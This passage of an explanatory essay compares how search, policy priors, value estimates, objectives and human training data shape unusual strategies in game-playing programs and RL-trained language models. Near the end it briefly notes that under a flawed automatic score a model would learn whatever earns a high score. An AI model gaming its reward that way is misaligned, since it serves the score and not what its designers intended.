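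| Rules | Retrain the program without castling, for example | Plans that depend on castling would disappear, and others might replace them |

Experiments that change the rules, the objective or the search used in training require retraining the network, which also changes its prior and value estimate. They show what the program needed to learn a strategy. Experiments that remove search during play or swap the value estimates show what the trained program needs to choose that strategy. A program may need search to learn a strategy but not to choose it after training.

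### How strong the programs are without search

With five seconds of search per move, the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. When Silver and colleagues had its raw network play the most probable move in every position, without search, the rating was 3,055. The raw network was clearly much weaker, though the win rate implied by the 2,130-point gap, about one game in 200,000, is too low to check by playing. The raw network was still almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the version that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015.

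These ratings measure strength, not originality. A raw network can open with an early 3-3 invasion and then lose a large group on move 150 through a miscalculation. If it makes one such mistake per game, search will add many rating points even if search played no part in choosing the invasion. To find out how much of the unusual play depends on search during the game, someone would have to count the program's unusual moves with and without search.

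*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tested the policy prior and the value estimate separately in chess. A program with only a value estimate evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves its opponent worst off. The ratings come from a tournament between the programs, and the puzzle scores show how many of 10,000 puzzles each program solved completely.

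| Program | Policy prior only | Value estimate only | Both, with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, Elo | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela Chess Zero, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Both programs played better when they chose moves by the value estimate than by the prior, and they played best with search. This comparison somewhat favours the value estimate, because using it means evaluating about 30 positions per move, while the prior comes from evaluating only the current position.

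Search still improves on the prior even though training copies the results of search into it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict the consequences of its moves instead of being given the rules to search with. In Go, longer searches made MuZero much stronger throughout its training. This fits the idea that a better prior lets the next search look further along promising lines, where it can find something new.

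### Search while learning and search while playing

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes and tested them on eight tasks, including 9-by-9 Go, two Atari video games and three simulated movement tasks. Scores are scaled so that 0% is the level of an untrained network and 100% is the level of the full program.

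| What the program used tree search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looked one step ahead to compute its training targets) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing moves in training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing moves after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training. Search gave the network better targets to learn from, and the better moves also led to more useful positions. Removing search after training lowered performance by less than ten percentage points.

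The median understates how much search matters in board games. Search after training helped a lot in only two tasks, Go and a movement task in which the program has to swing up a pendulum with two joints.

In Go, Hamrick and colleagues got reasonable results when the searches used for training looked only two steps ahead. The gains from shallow searches can accumulate over many rounds, because each search starts from a prior that already contains the results of earlier ones. However, the full program won only 72% of its 9-by-9 games against a bot at the level of a strong amateur. It is unclear whether two steps would be enough to learn the strategies that AlphaGo Zero found on the full board.

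### Grandmaster-level chess learned from a search engine

Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network to play chess without any tree search. They took the positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which gave them about 15 billion evaluations. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. To play, the transformer evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted evaluation.

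The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of the puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised the answers. It had learned to apply the results of Stockfish's searches to new positions.

This shows that a network can play well without searching during the game, but not that it can discover strong play without search, because every evaluation the transformer learned from came from a search. Ruoss and colleagues point out that a network trained this way is unlikely to become much better than its teacher. In their tournament, the transformer was still about 400 Elo points weaker than Stockfish.

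The transformer's rating was only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess, possibly because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. It also had some help from search in won games. When several moves seemed to win, the transformer sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among its top moves in those positions.

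### Look-ahead inside the network

A program without tree search may still look ahead, because its network can work out future moves internally while evaluating a single position. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in the policy prior of Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela's network is a transformer that stores separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

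One of their puzzles begins with a white knight moving to g6. A black pawn has to capture it, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, although nothing happens on h4 until White's next turn. The researchers tested this on 22,500 puzzles:

1. They made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece. They looked for changes that had a large effect on the network's choice but little effect on a weaker network, which was less likely to be looking ahead.
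2. They ran the network on both positions and saved the activations.
3. They ran it on the original position again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
4. They measured how much less probable the correct move became.

In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square of the player's next move had an effect large enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For most other squares, even the largest effect in each puzzle would lower it only to about 37% on average. A probe identified the destination of the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

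These puzzles were unusually likely to involve look-ahead, because the researchers chose ones that this network could solve and a weaker one could not. They also followed only the best line in each. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer lines and found traces of the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, which is the player's fourth. The probe's accuracy for that move was low, though better than for an untrained network. Cruz also found that disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to another, so it seems to consider more than one. The strength of these effects depended heavily on the type of position.

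The results make it harder to separate the contribution of search from that of the network's prior, because a network playing without search still calculates some of its moves instead of relying only on learned patterns. But looking four moves ahead cannot explain AlphaZero's longest plans. In the game in which it shut Stockfish's queen in the corner, Black resigned more than 30 moves after the rook reached f6.

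### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found that the same Leela network can work out the right move and still not choose it. They converted each layer's activations into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The look-ahead in these "forgotten puzzles" worked much as it did in the puzzles the network solved.

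Most of the correct moves were forcing, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. The network usually played a quiet move instead. Its last layers put more weight on keeping its own king safe and limiting the opponent's threats. When the researchers changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. They conclude that preferences for safe play, which work well in most games, had overridden the solution.

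The value estimate comes from the same network as the prior, but in 97.0% of the puzzles it was higher after the correct move than after the move the prior chose. Search usually led to the correct move, which received 93.1% of the visits on average when the researchers ran the search used in self-play.

These preferences for safe play probably came from Leela's own games, since the network learned from searches by an earlier version of the program. Self-play can therefore produce habits that lead a program to miss a good move, much as human teaching kept players from invading early at the 3-3 point.

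### Search, the value estimate or the objective

The training loop is the best argument that new strategies come from search and that the network only stores them. The prior is trained only to imitate search results, so it can learn to give a move a high probability only after searches have chosen that move, or similar moves in other positions. MuZero's results are consistent with this, since it learned much better when it used tree search in training. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer shows that a network can store what search has found.

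But search departs from the prior only where it finds a difference in value, so a new strategy may actually come from the value estimate. This is also the part of the network trained directly on the results of games.

AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices are the best evidence for this view. The search could hardly have calculated the more than 30 moves to Black's resignation, so the value estimate must have favoured positions with the trapped queen long before the search could find a win. The forgotten puzzles also support it, because the value estimate was nearly always right where the prior was wrong.

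However, the value estimate works poorly on its own in some tasks. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with one that ignored the prior and tried moves in a fixed order, performance collapsed. In the puzzle game Sokoban, choosing the move with the highest value one step ahead was much worse than following the prior. The researchers suggest that the network misjudges positions reached by moves it seldom makes, because it rarely saw those positions in training. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) also reports that search without the prior failed in two of three small control and video-game tasks. MuZero's errors in predicting the consequences of moves contributed to these failures. AlphaZero avoids such errors because its search uses the real rules.

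In chess, by contrast, AlphaZero's value estimate alone beat its prior alone. The programs looked only one move ahead in both this test and the Sokoban test, so search depth can't explain the difference. AlphaZero's training may have included more bad moves, because it played 44 million games and chose its early moves partly at random.

A third view is that the strategies come from the objective, and that search, prior and value estimate are only ways of finding them. The rules and the objective determine the best moves, so any good enough method should find them. This would explain why AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero both arrived at the early 3-3 invasion.

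In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used the same method to retrain AlphaZero under nine altered sets of chess rules. Its strategies changed with the rules. In ordinary chess, their network strongly favoured the Berlin Defence, to which White's main reply is to castle. Without castling, this line disappeared and play after 1. e4 became more varied. The researchers estimated that there were 40 times as many plausible sequences over the next 20 moves, counting both sides. Some of this increase could be due to chance, since separate AlphaZero networks differ in how strongly they favour the Berlin even in ordinary chess.

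Another variant changed the objective but not how the pieces move. In ordinary chess, the game is a draw by stalemate if the player to move has no legal move and is not in check. When the researchers counted stalemate as a win for the player who forced it, 37.2% of decisive games ended that way. AlphaZero often forced stalemate when it could also have given checkmate, because both were worth the same. In a variant that allowed players to capture their own pieces, it sometimes captured its own queen in a won position. This need not have had a strategic purpose, because the objective did not reward winning quickly and a win without the queen was worth as much as a win with it.

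The objective explains such oddities well, but not most of the differences from human play. People have also tried to win at Go for centuries, under much the same rules, but they seldom invaded early at the 3-3 point. The objective also doesn't explain errors that make KataGo lose games, such as its misjudgement of rings of stones.

Different strategies probably come from different parts of the program. A short forcing combination that the prior misses most likely comes from search at play time, and a sacrifice that pays off 30 moves later most likely comes from the value estimate. An unusual joseki more likely comes from the prior, which was trained on the results of earlier searches.

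Researchers could test where a new strategy comes from by comparing saved versions of a network from different stages of training. For the early 3-3 invasion, for example, they would measure the move's prior probability, its share of the visits in a search, and the value estimate for the position right after it. If the search began to favour the invasion while that value estimate was still lower than the one for the usual move, the search would have found the invasion by looking further ahead. If the value estimate rose first, it would have guided the search to the invasion. If the prior rose before either, that would suggest that the network had generalised from other positions.

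Testing the objective would require more training runs, some rewarding only winning, as usual, and others also rewarding the margin of victory, with both short and long searches in each group. If the invasion became common in all the runs that rewarded only winning and in none of the others, the objective would be responsible. None of these studies tested an individual strategy this way.

### Three probabilities for one move

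We can learn a good deal about where a single move in a finished program comes from by looking at its probability in a prior trained on human data, in the program's final policy prior, and after search. In one of the forgotten puzzles, a checkmate in two moves, the final prior gave the correct first move a probability of 5.8%. This fell to 1.0% when Sandmann and colleagues cut a single connection that carries information about the player's next move, so some of the probability came from look-ahead inside the network.

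They do not give the search result for this puzzle, so the example uses 93%, the average for all the forgotten puzzles. If a network trained on human games gave the move a hypothetical 2%, the three numbers would be 2%, 6% and 93%. The move would then depart from human play, and the program would have found it by searching during play, guided by the value estimate.

But strong players look for forcing moves such as checks, so the human-data figure could just as well be 60%. The search would then have restored a move that people would find and that the network's own habits had suppressed. Other combinations lead to different conclusions:

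| Human-data prior | Final policy prior | After search | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 93% | Search at play time found a move that neither people nor the raw network would expect |
| 2% | 90% | 93% | The departure is a habit of the program, probably from earlier searches |
| 2% | 90% | 5% | The raw network departs from human play, but the search rejects its move |
| 60% | 6% | 93% | The search restored a human move that the program's habits had suppressed |
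| 60% | 2% | 3% | The program has dropped a human move and no longer needs search to avoid it |

The numbers in the second row could be misleading, because a move with a prior of 90% would get about 90% of the visits even if it were no better than the human alternative. AlphaZero's preference between the Berlin Defence and 3...a6 may be an example of this.

To check, researchers could give the two moves equal priors in the current position and rerun the search, leaving the priors in later positions unchanged so that the search still follows sensible lines. If the program's move again received most of the visits, the search would have rated it better. If the visits split evenly, the program's original preference would have come from the prior, and its move would have no measurable advantage over the human move.

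## What happens when training starts from human data

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, so its early 3-3 invasions cannot show that a program overrode tendencies learned from human data. Earlier versions of AlphaGo started from human games and also departed from human practice, as did programs for the negotiation game Diplomacy. The evidence on language models that learn to solve maths problems is more disputed.

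### AlphaGo's departures from its human start

In the second game of the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a mistake to commentators. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. If the probability AlphaGo had learned from human games for this move was low, its search and value estimate must have outweighed that probability.

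AlphaGo Master's public games offer more evidence. Between 29 December 2016 and 4 January 2017, an unknown player using the names Master and Magister won 60 games in a row against professionals on the Go servers Tygem and FoxGo, though Scientific American noted that one game may not have been a win. *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo* (Bambusch, 2017) lists Park Jungwhan, then South Korea's top player, among the losers. According to *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (American Go E-Journal, 2017), Hassabis then revealed that the player was a new prototype of AlphaGo and that DeepMind had arranged the unofficial games to check that it was working. The games were fast, which favours a program, so the results are weak evidence of whether any particular opening was good.

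*Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, April 2017) described two new openings from AlphaGo's "recent games", which presumably include these 60. One was the early 3-3 invasion, in which AlphaGo left out the last exchanges of the textbook sequence. This left the invader's corner slightly less secure, but it also left the defender's wall weaker, and the invader could still escape along the side or finish the sequence later.

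The other departure was in the "Magic Sword", a complex family of joseki. Baker and Fan write that AlphaGo had learned modern joseki from its human training data and usually followed them, but here it often took territory and let itself be shut in. This gives the opponent a powerful wall, so most players would not consider it. AlphaGo then approached the wall, which could become a target if the opponent didn't reinforce it. In another game, AlphaGo played six stones along the second line from the edge, despite a Go proverb that playing there brings "only defeat". The stones surrounded just four points of territory, but they kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo gradually reduced White's influence and took a winning lead.

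Master could reach the early 3-3 invasion starting from human games, as AlphaGo Zero did starting from random moves. This is less surprising because the two programs shared a learning algorithm, so Master's move choices imitated people only at the start of training. Human data may still have kept Master from finding other ideas, but its heavy loss to AlphaGo Zero does not show how much, because Master also used handcrafted features that AlphaGo Zero lacked.

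### A search with an adjustable pull towards human play

Designers can also choose how far a search may move away from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the program two goals, to win and to play like the people it learned from. It maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · D(π‖τ)

Here π(a) is the probability with which the program plays move a, Q(a) is the value of the move, and τ(a) is its human-data prior. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π and τ differ. The number λ sets the cost of differing from people. For fixed values, the solution is

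π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Each move's weight is its human probability, τ, multiplied by a factor that depends on its value, Q. If move B is better than move A but people play it less often, B gets more weight than A when (Q(B) − Q(A))/λ is greater than ln(τ(A)/τ(B)).

In the earlier example, people choose move A 99% of the time and move B 1% of the time. A has a value of 0.10 and B has a value of 0.40.

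| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.1% | 16.9% |
| 0.065 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.05 | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.003% | 99.997% |

The preferred move changes at a λ of about 0.065. If people played B only once in a million games, λ would have to fall to about 0.022 before the program preferred it. If the prior gave B a probability of exactly zero, the program would never play it, however good it was.

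The formula comes from the algorithm that Jacob and colleagues designed for Diplomacy. Monte Carlo tree search is similarly pulled towards its prior, but it measures the difference between π and τ in the opposite direction, so its probabilities follow a different formula. In tree search, the constant k in the selection formula sets the strength of the pull.

### Chess and Go players search too

Jacob and colleagues tested whether search always makes an imitation of human play less accurate. They took networks that had learned to predict the moves of chess players at three rating levels and of Go professionals, added a tree search of 50 simulations, and tried values of k from 10 down to 0.5. The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the player's move.

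| Players | Network alone | Search, best k | Search, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

A search with a strong pull towards the prior predicted people's moves slightly better than the network alone, probably because people also look ahead and a network trained to imitate their moves doesn't fully reproduce the effects of that. The gain in chess was largest for the strongest players, who presumably calculate most. When the search relied more on its value estimates, at a k of 0.5, it predicted every group's moves worse than the network alone.

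The search also made the programs much stronger. At some settings, the program with search won more than 90% of its games against the network alone and still predicted human moves better. Part of this lead may come from the fact that both sides chose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities. The network alone would sometimes play a blunder to which it gave a small probability, and search reduces such probabilities. Still, the experiment shows that adding search to a weak imitator can make its play both stronger and more human, up to the point where further search makes it less human.

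### Conventions in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, it often helps to share the other players' conventions, which isn't necessary for beating an opponent in chess or Go. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. Players need each other's help to make progress, and one unit can support another's attack only if the two orders match exactly. The programs below played a version without talking, so players had to guess what their allies would do.

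Jacob and colleagues varied λ in this game. At a λ of 0.1, their program predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation network did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. A milder pull towards human play, with λ at 0.001, made the program about 5% stronger than a similar search with no such pull and about 6% better at predicting people.

Even with λ set to zero, this program would have depended partly on human data, because its search considered at most 30 actions per player, all drawn from the imitation network. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) put the number of possible actions per turn at more than 10²⁰, so the network excluded nearly all of them before the search began.

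A program called DORA learned Diplomacy without any human data, starting from random play and using a method similar to AlphaZero's. In a two-player version of the game, it beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the full seven-player game, researchers tested one program against six copies of another, so a score of 14.3%, or one seventh, means that the single program did as well as the average copy.

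| Single program | Six copies of | Score of the single program |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, based on human data | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play program started from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play program started from human data | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did badly among programs that played like people, and those programs did far worse among copies of DORA. Weakness can't explain both results. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, the most likely explanation is that each group had its own conventions, such as which unit attacks and which supports it. The second training run supports this, because the two versions of DORA learned by the same method but still did badly among each other's copies.

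Starting from networks trained on human games made a large difference. The self-play program that did so scored 36.3% against copies of SearchBot, more than three times DORA's score. It also kept using the original human-trained network to suggest actions throughout its training games.

### A human start without a lasting pull

Finding out how much of the benefit came from the start alone requires comparing this program with one that was free to change. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made this comparison in games among a mixed group of programs.

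| How human data entered training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not at all (DORA) | 13% |
| Networks started from human data, then changed freely | 15% |
| The same, but the human-trained network kept suggesting actions in training | 20% |
| A pull towards a fixed human-data prior throughout training (Diplodocus) | 28% to 29% |

In Diplomacy, the program that started from human data and then changed freely got worse at predicting human moves as training went on. The version of Diplodocus with the stronger pull toward human play throughout training improved its score and still predicted human moves accurately.

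Diplodocus uses more than one λ. During training and search, it models the other players as having various values of λ, some high, so it predicts that they will behave roughly like people. After the first turn, it chooses its own orders with a λ of 0.0001. It can depart from human play when that is to its advantage, because it predicts fairly well how people will respond.

Bakhtin and colleagues also entered programs in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 games had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% on average, and DORA scored 13%. With 50 games per program, these averages have standard errors of three or four points, so Diplodocus was clearly better than DORA but not necessarily better than the best people. DORA's unfamiliar conventions prevented it from playing at a superhuman level, but it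 still scored close to an equal share for seven players, which is about 14%.

### Rewarding a language model for correct answers

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and learns this from a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. Researchers call the result a base model. Its probabilities resemble a human-data prior, though over tokens and not moves. Many developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a computer can check. A common algorithm, GRPO, works like this:

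1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, for example eight.
2. A program checks each one and gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If one answer out of eight is correct, it gets about +2.6 and the others about −0.4.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with positive scores more probable and those in answers with negative scores less probable.

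If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this training teaches models to solve new problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. So pass@256 shows roughly how many problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 shows how reliably it solves them.

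In one experiment, they trained a base model with seven billion parameters on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others of the same type:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on the first attempt, but when each model had 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model. It had become more reliable on problems the base model could already solve, but had lost some of the rarer solutions. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and on programming and visual problems. On one set of 30 maths problems, a base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those and no others.

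Lucky guesses explain few of the base model's solutions. A manual review of the reasoning behind its correct answers found at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 hardest school-maths problems it solved, and for five of six problems in a harder set.

The result changes when a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, a process called distillation. A model trained this way solved more problems than its base model at every k tested. A model of this size can therefore pick up new methods, so the limit seems to come from how it learns.

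### How firm is the limit?

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of the trained models is "bounded by" that of the base model, but some of their results are weak evidence against this. On a set of 500 easier problems, models trained with each of the six algorithms they compared had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. The difference was between one and six problems, so it may be due to chance. In programming, one trained model also solved a problem that its starting model had not solved.

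The training was also short. If each step used one batch of 128 problems with 8 answers each, 450 steps produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's first run. Raising the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32 improved pass@128 slightly, but the base model still scored higher. The researchers leave open whether a model trained on a larger scale could overtake it.

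More training would help most if the model could build new solutions from steps it already knows. A problem might require two unusual steps, each of which the base model takes 1% of the time. The base model takes both in only 0.01% of its attempts, so a group of eight answers almost never includes a correct one. If the model first practises on easier problems that require one step each, about 8% of its groups will include a correct answer. Once it takes each step half the time, it takes both in 25% of its attempts. The trained model would then solve a problem that the base model would have only about a 2.5% chance of solving in 256 attempts, even though both steps came from the base model.

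The argument depends on what counts as new. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network played randomly and gave every legal move some probability, so the trained program never played a move that the untrained network could not have chosen. But in practice, the untrained network could not play a good game of 200 moves. Similarly, a language model could learn new solutions without learning any new steps.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the other side of the dispute, answering yes to the question that Yue and colleagues asked. Its full title ends with the same words as their question, "Beyond the Base Model". A curriculum is a planned order of training problems, usually from easier to harder, as in the example above. The question was still in dispute in June 2026, more than a year after the original study.

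David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, give a more general answer in their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025). They expect programs to learn mainly from their own interaction with an environment. Yue and colleagues cite the essay when they discuss how to get past the limits of the base model. In their experiments, a model gave one answer and received one reward. A program that acts, sees what happens and tries again could encounter facts that no human text contains. AlphaGo Zero learned everything it knew from its own games, which is a good reason to expect discoveries from this approach. But its success does not show that a language model will learn as well from an environment where results are slow or hard to judge.

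### What carries over from board games

Both kinds of training make rare but successful choices more common. A Go move with a prior probability of 1%, or a solution that a language model finds in 1% of its attempts, can become the usual choice. Several features that made this work well in board games are weaker or missing in language models.

| | Chess and Go | Language models in maths |
|---|---|---|
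| Rules | Exact, so a search can work out every next position | No automatic check on each step of ordinary written reasoning |
| Score | The rules determine who won | A checker can confirm the final answer, but bad reasoning sometimes leads to it |
| Trials | Millions of games | Hundreds of thousands of answers in the experiment above |
| Choices | About 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go | Tens of thousands of tokens at each step |

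Human data matters much more for language models than for Go programs because language models have far more choices. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, compared with 10³⁶⁰ sequences of moves in a whole game of Go. Yue and colleagues point out that a model starting from random text would almost never earn a reward. The base model makes learning possible because it writes sensible answers, but answers unlike those it usually writes are mostly nonsense, so training discourages them.

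Whatever the number of choices, self-play also gives a beginner program an opponent of equal strength. Nearly every Go game has a winner, so the program always has something to learn from. A maths problem doesn't adjust to the model's strength, so a weak model may never solve it. AlphaGo Zero's search also compared values at every move, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer a single score.

Outside maths and programming, the score is uncertain because no rule determines which essay or advice is better. If people judge the answers, their preferences become part of the objective, which may keep a model closer to human behaviour than its training data would. A flawed automatic score could move the model further from human behaviour, because it would learn whatever earns a high score.

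### Does human-like training data keep a search human-like?

The strongest evidence that starting from human data affects where training ends up comes from language models. In their main comparison of training algorithms, Yue and colleagues removed the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so nothing in the objective kept the models close to it. The trained models still mostly solved problems that the base model could already solve. Training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, and those depend largely on its human data. In Diplomacy, the starting point also affected which conventions self-play arrived at, and the program that began with human data did much better among human-like players than DORA, which trained without it.

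However, Master began with human games and still invaded early at the 3-3 point. The freely trained Diplomacy program also began with human data, and its play became less and less like people's. Both programs had an accurate score, practiced a great deal, and could try unusual actions often enough to learn that they worked.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the language-model study measured what a model can do, not what it usually does. Suppose a base model gives a strange but successful answer once in 100 attempts, and training raises this to 90 in 100. Its pass@256 hardly changes, since the base model would probably have found the answer within 256 attempts anyway. But the model now usually gives that answer, and a Go program's play changes in a similar way when it starts playing a move that people choose 1% of the time. A system can get the same effect without further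 training by producing 256 answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

Human data makes familiar behaviour easier to find, which matters most when there are many choices and rewards are rare. But if the system can find unusual behaviour that scores better, more search or training will tend to favour it, unless the designers keep steering the system towards human play, as they did in Diplodocus. The studies therefore don't support the claim that human-like training data is enough to keep a searching system's behaviour human-like.

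Researchers could check this for language models by repeating the Diplomacy measurement. They would train a separate model on solutions written by people, keep it fixed, and record the probability it assigns to the usual answers of the model being studied at each stage of that model's training. Yue and colleagues made a related comparison on two problems and found that the base model assigned quite high probability to the trained model's answers. But a base model only roughly approximates a person, and two problems are too few to show how a model's usual answers change during training.
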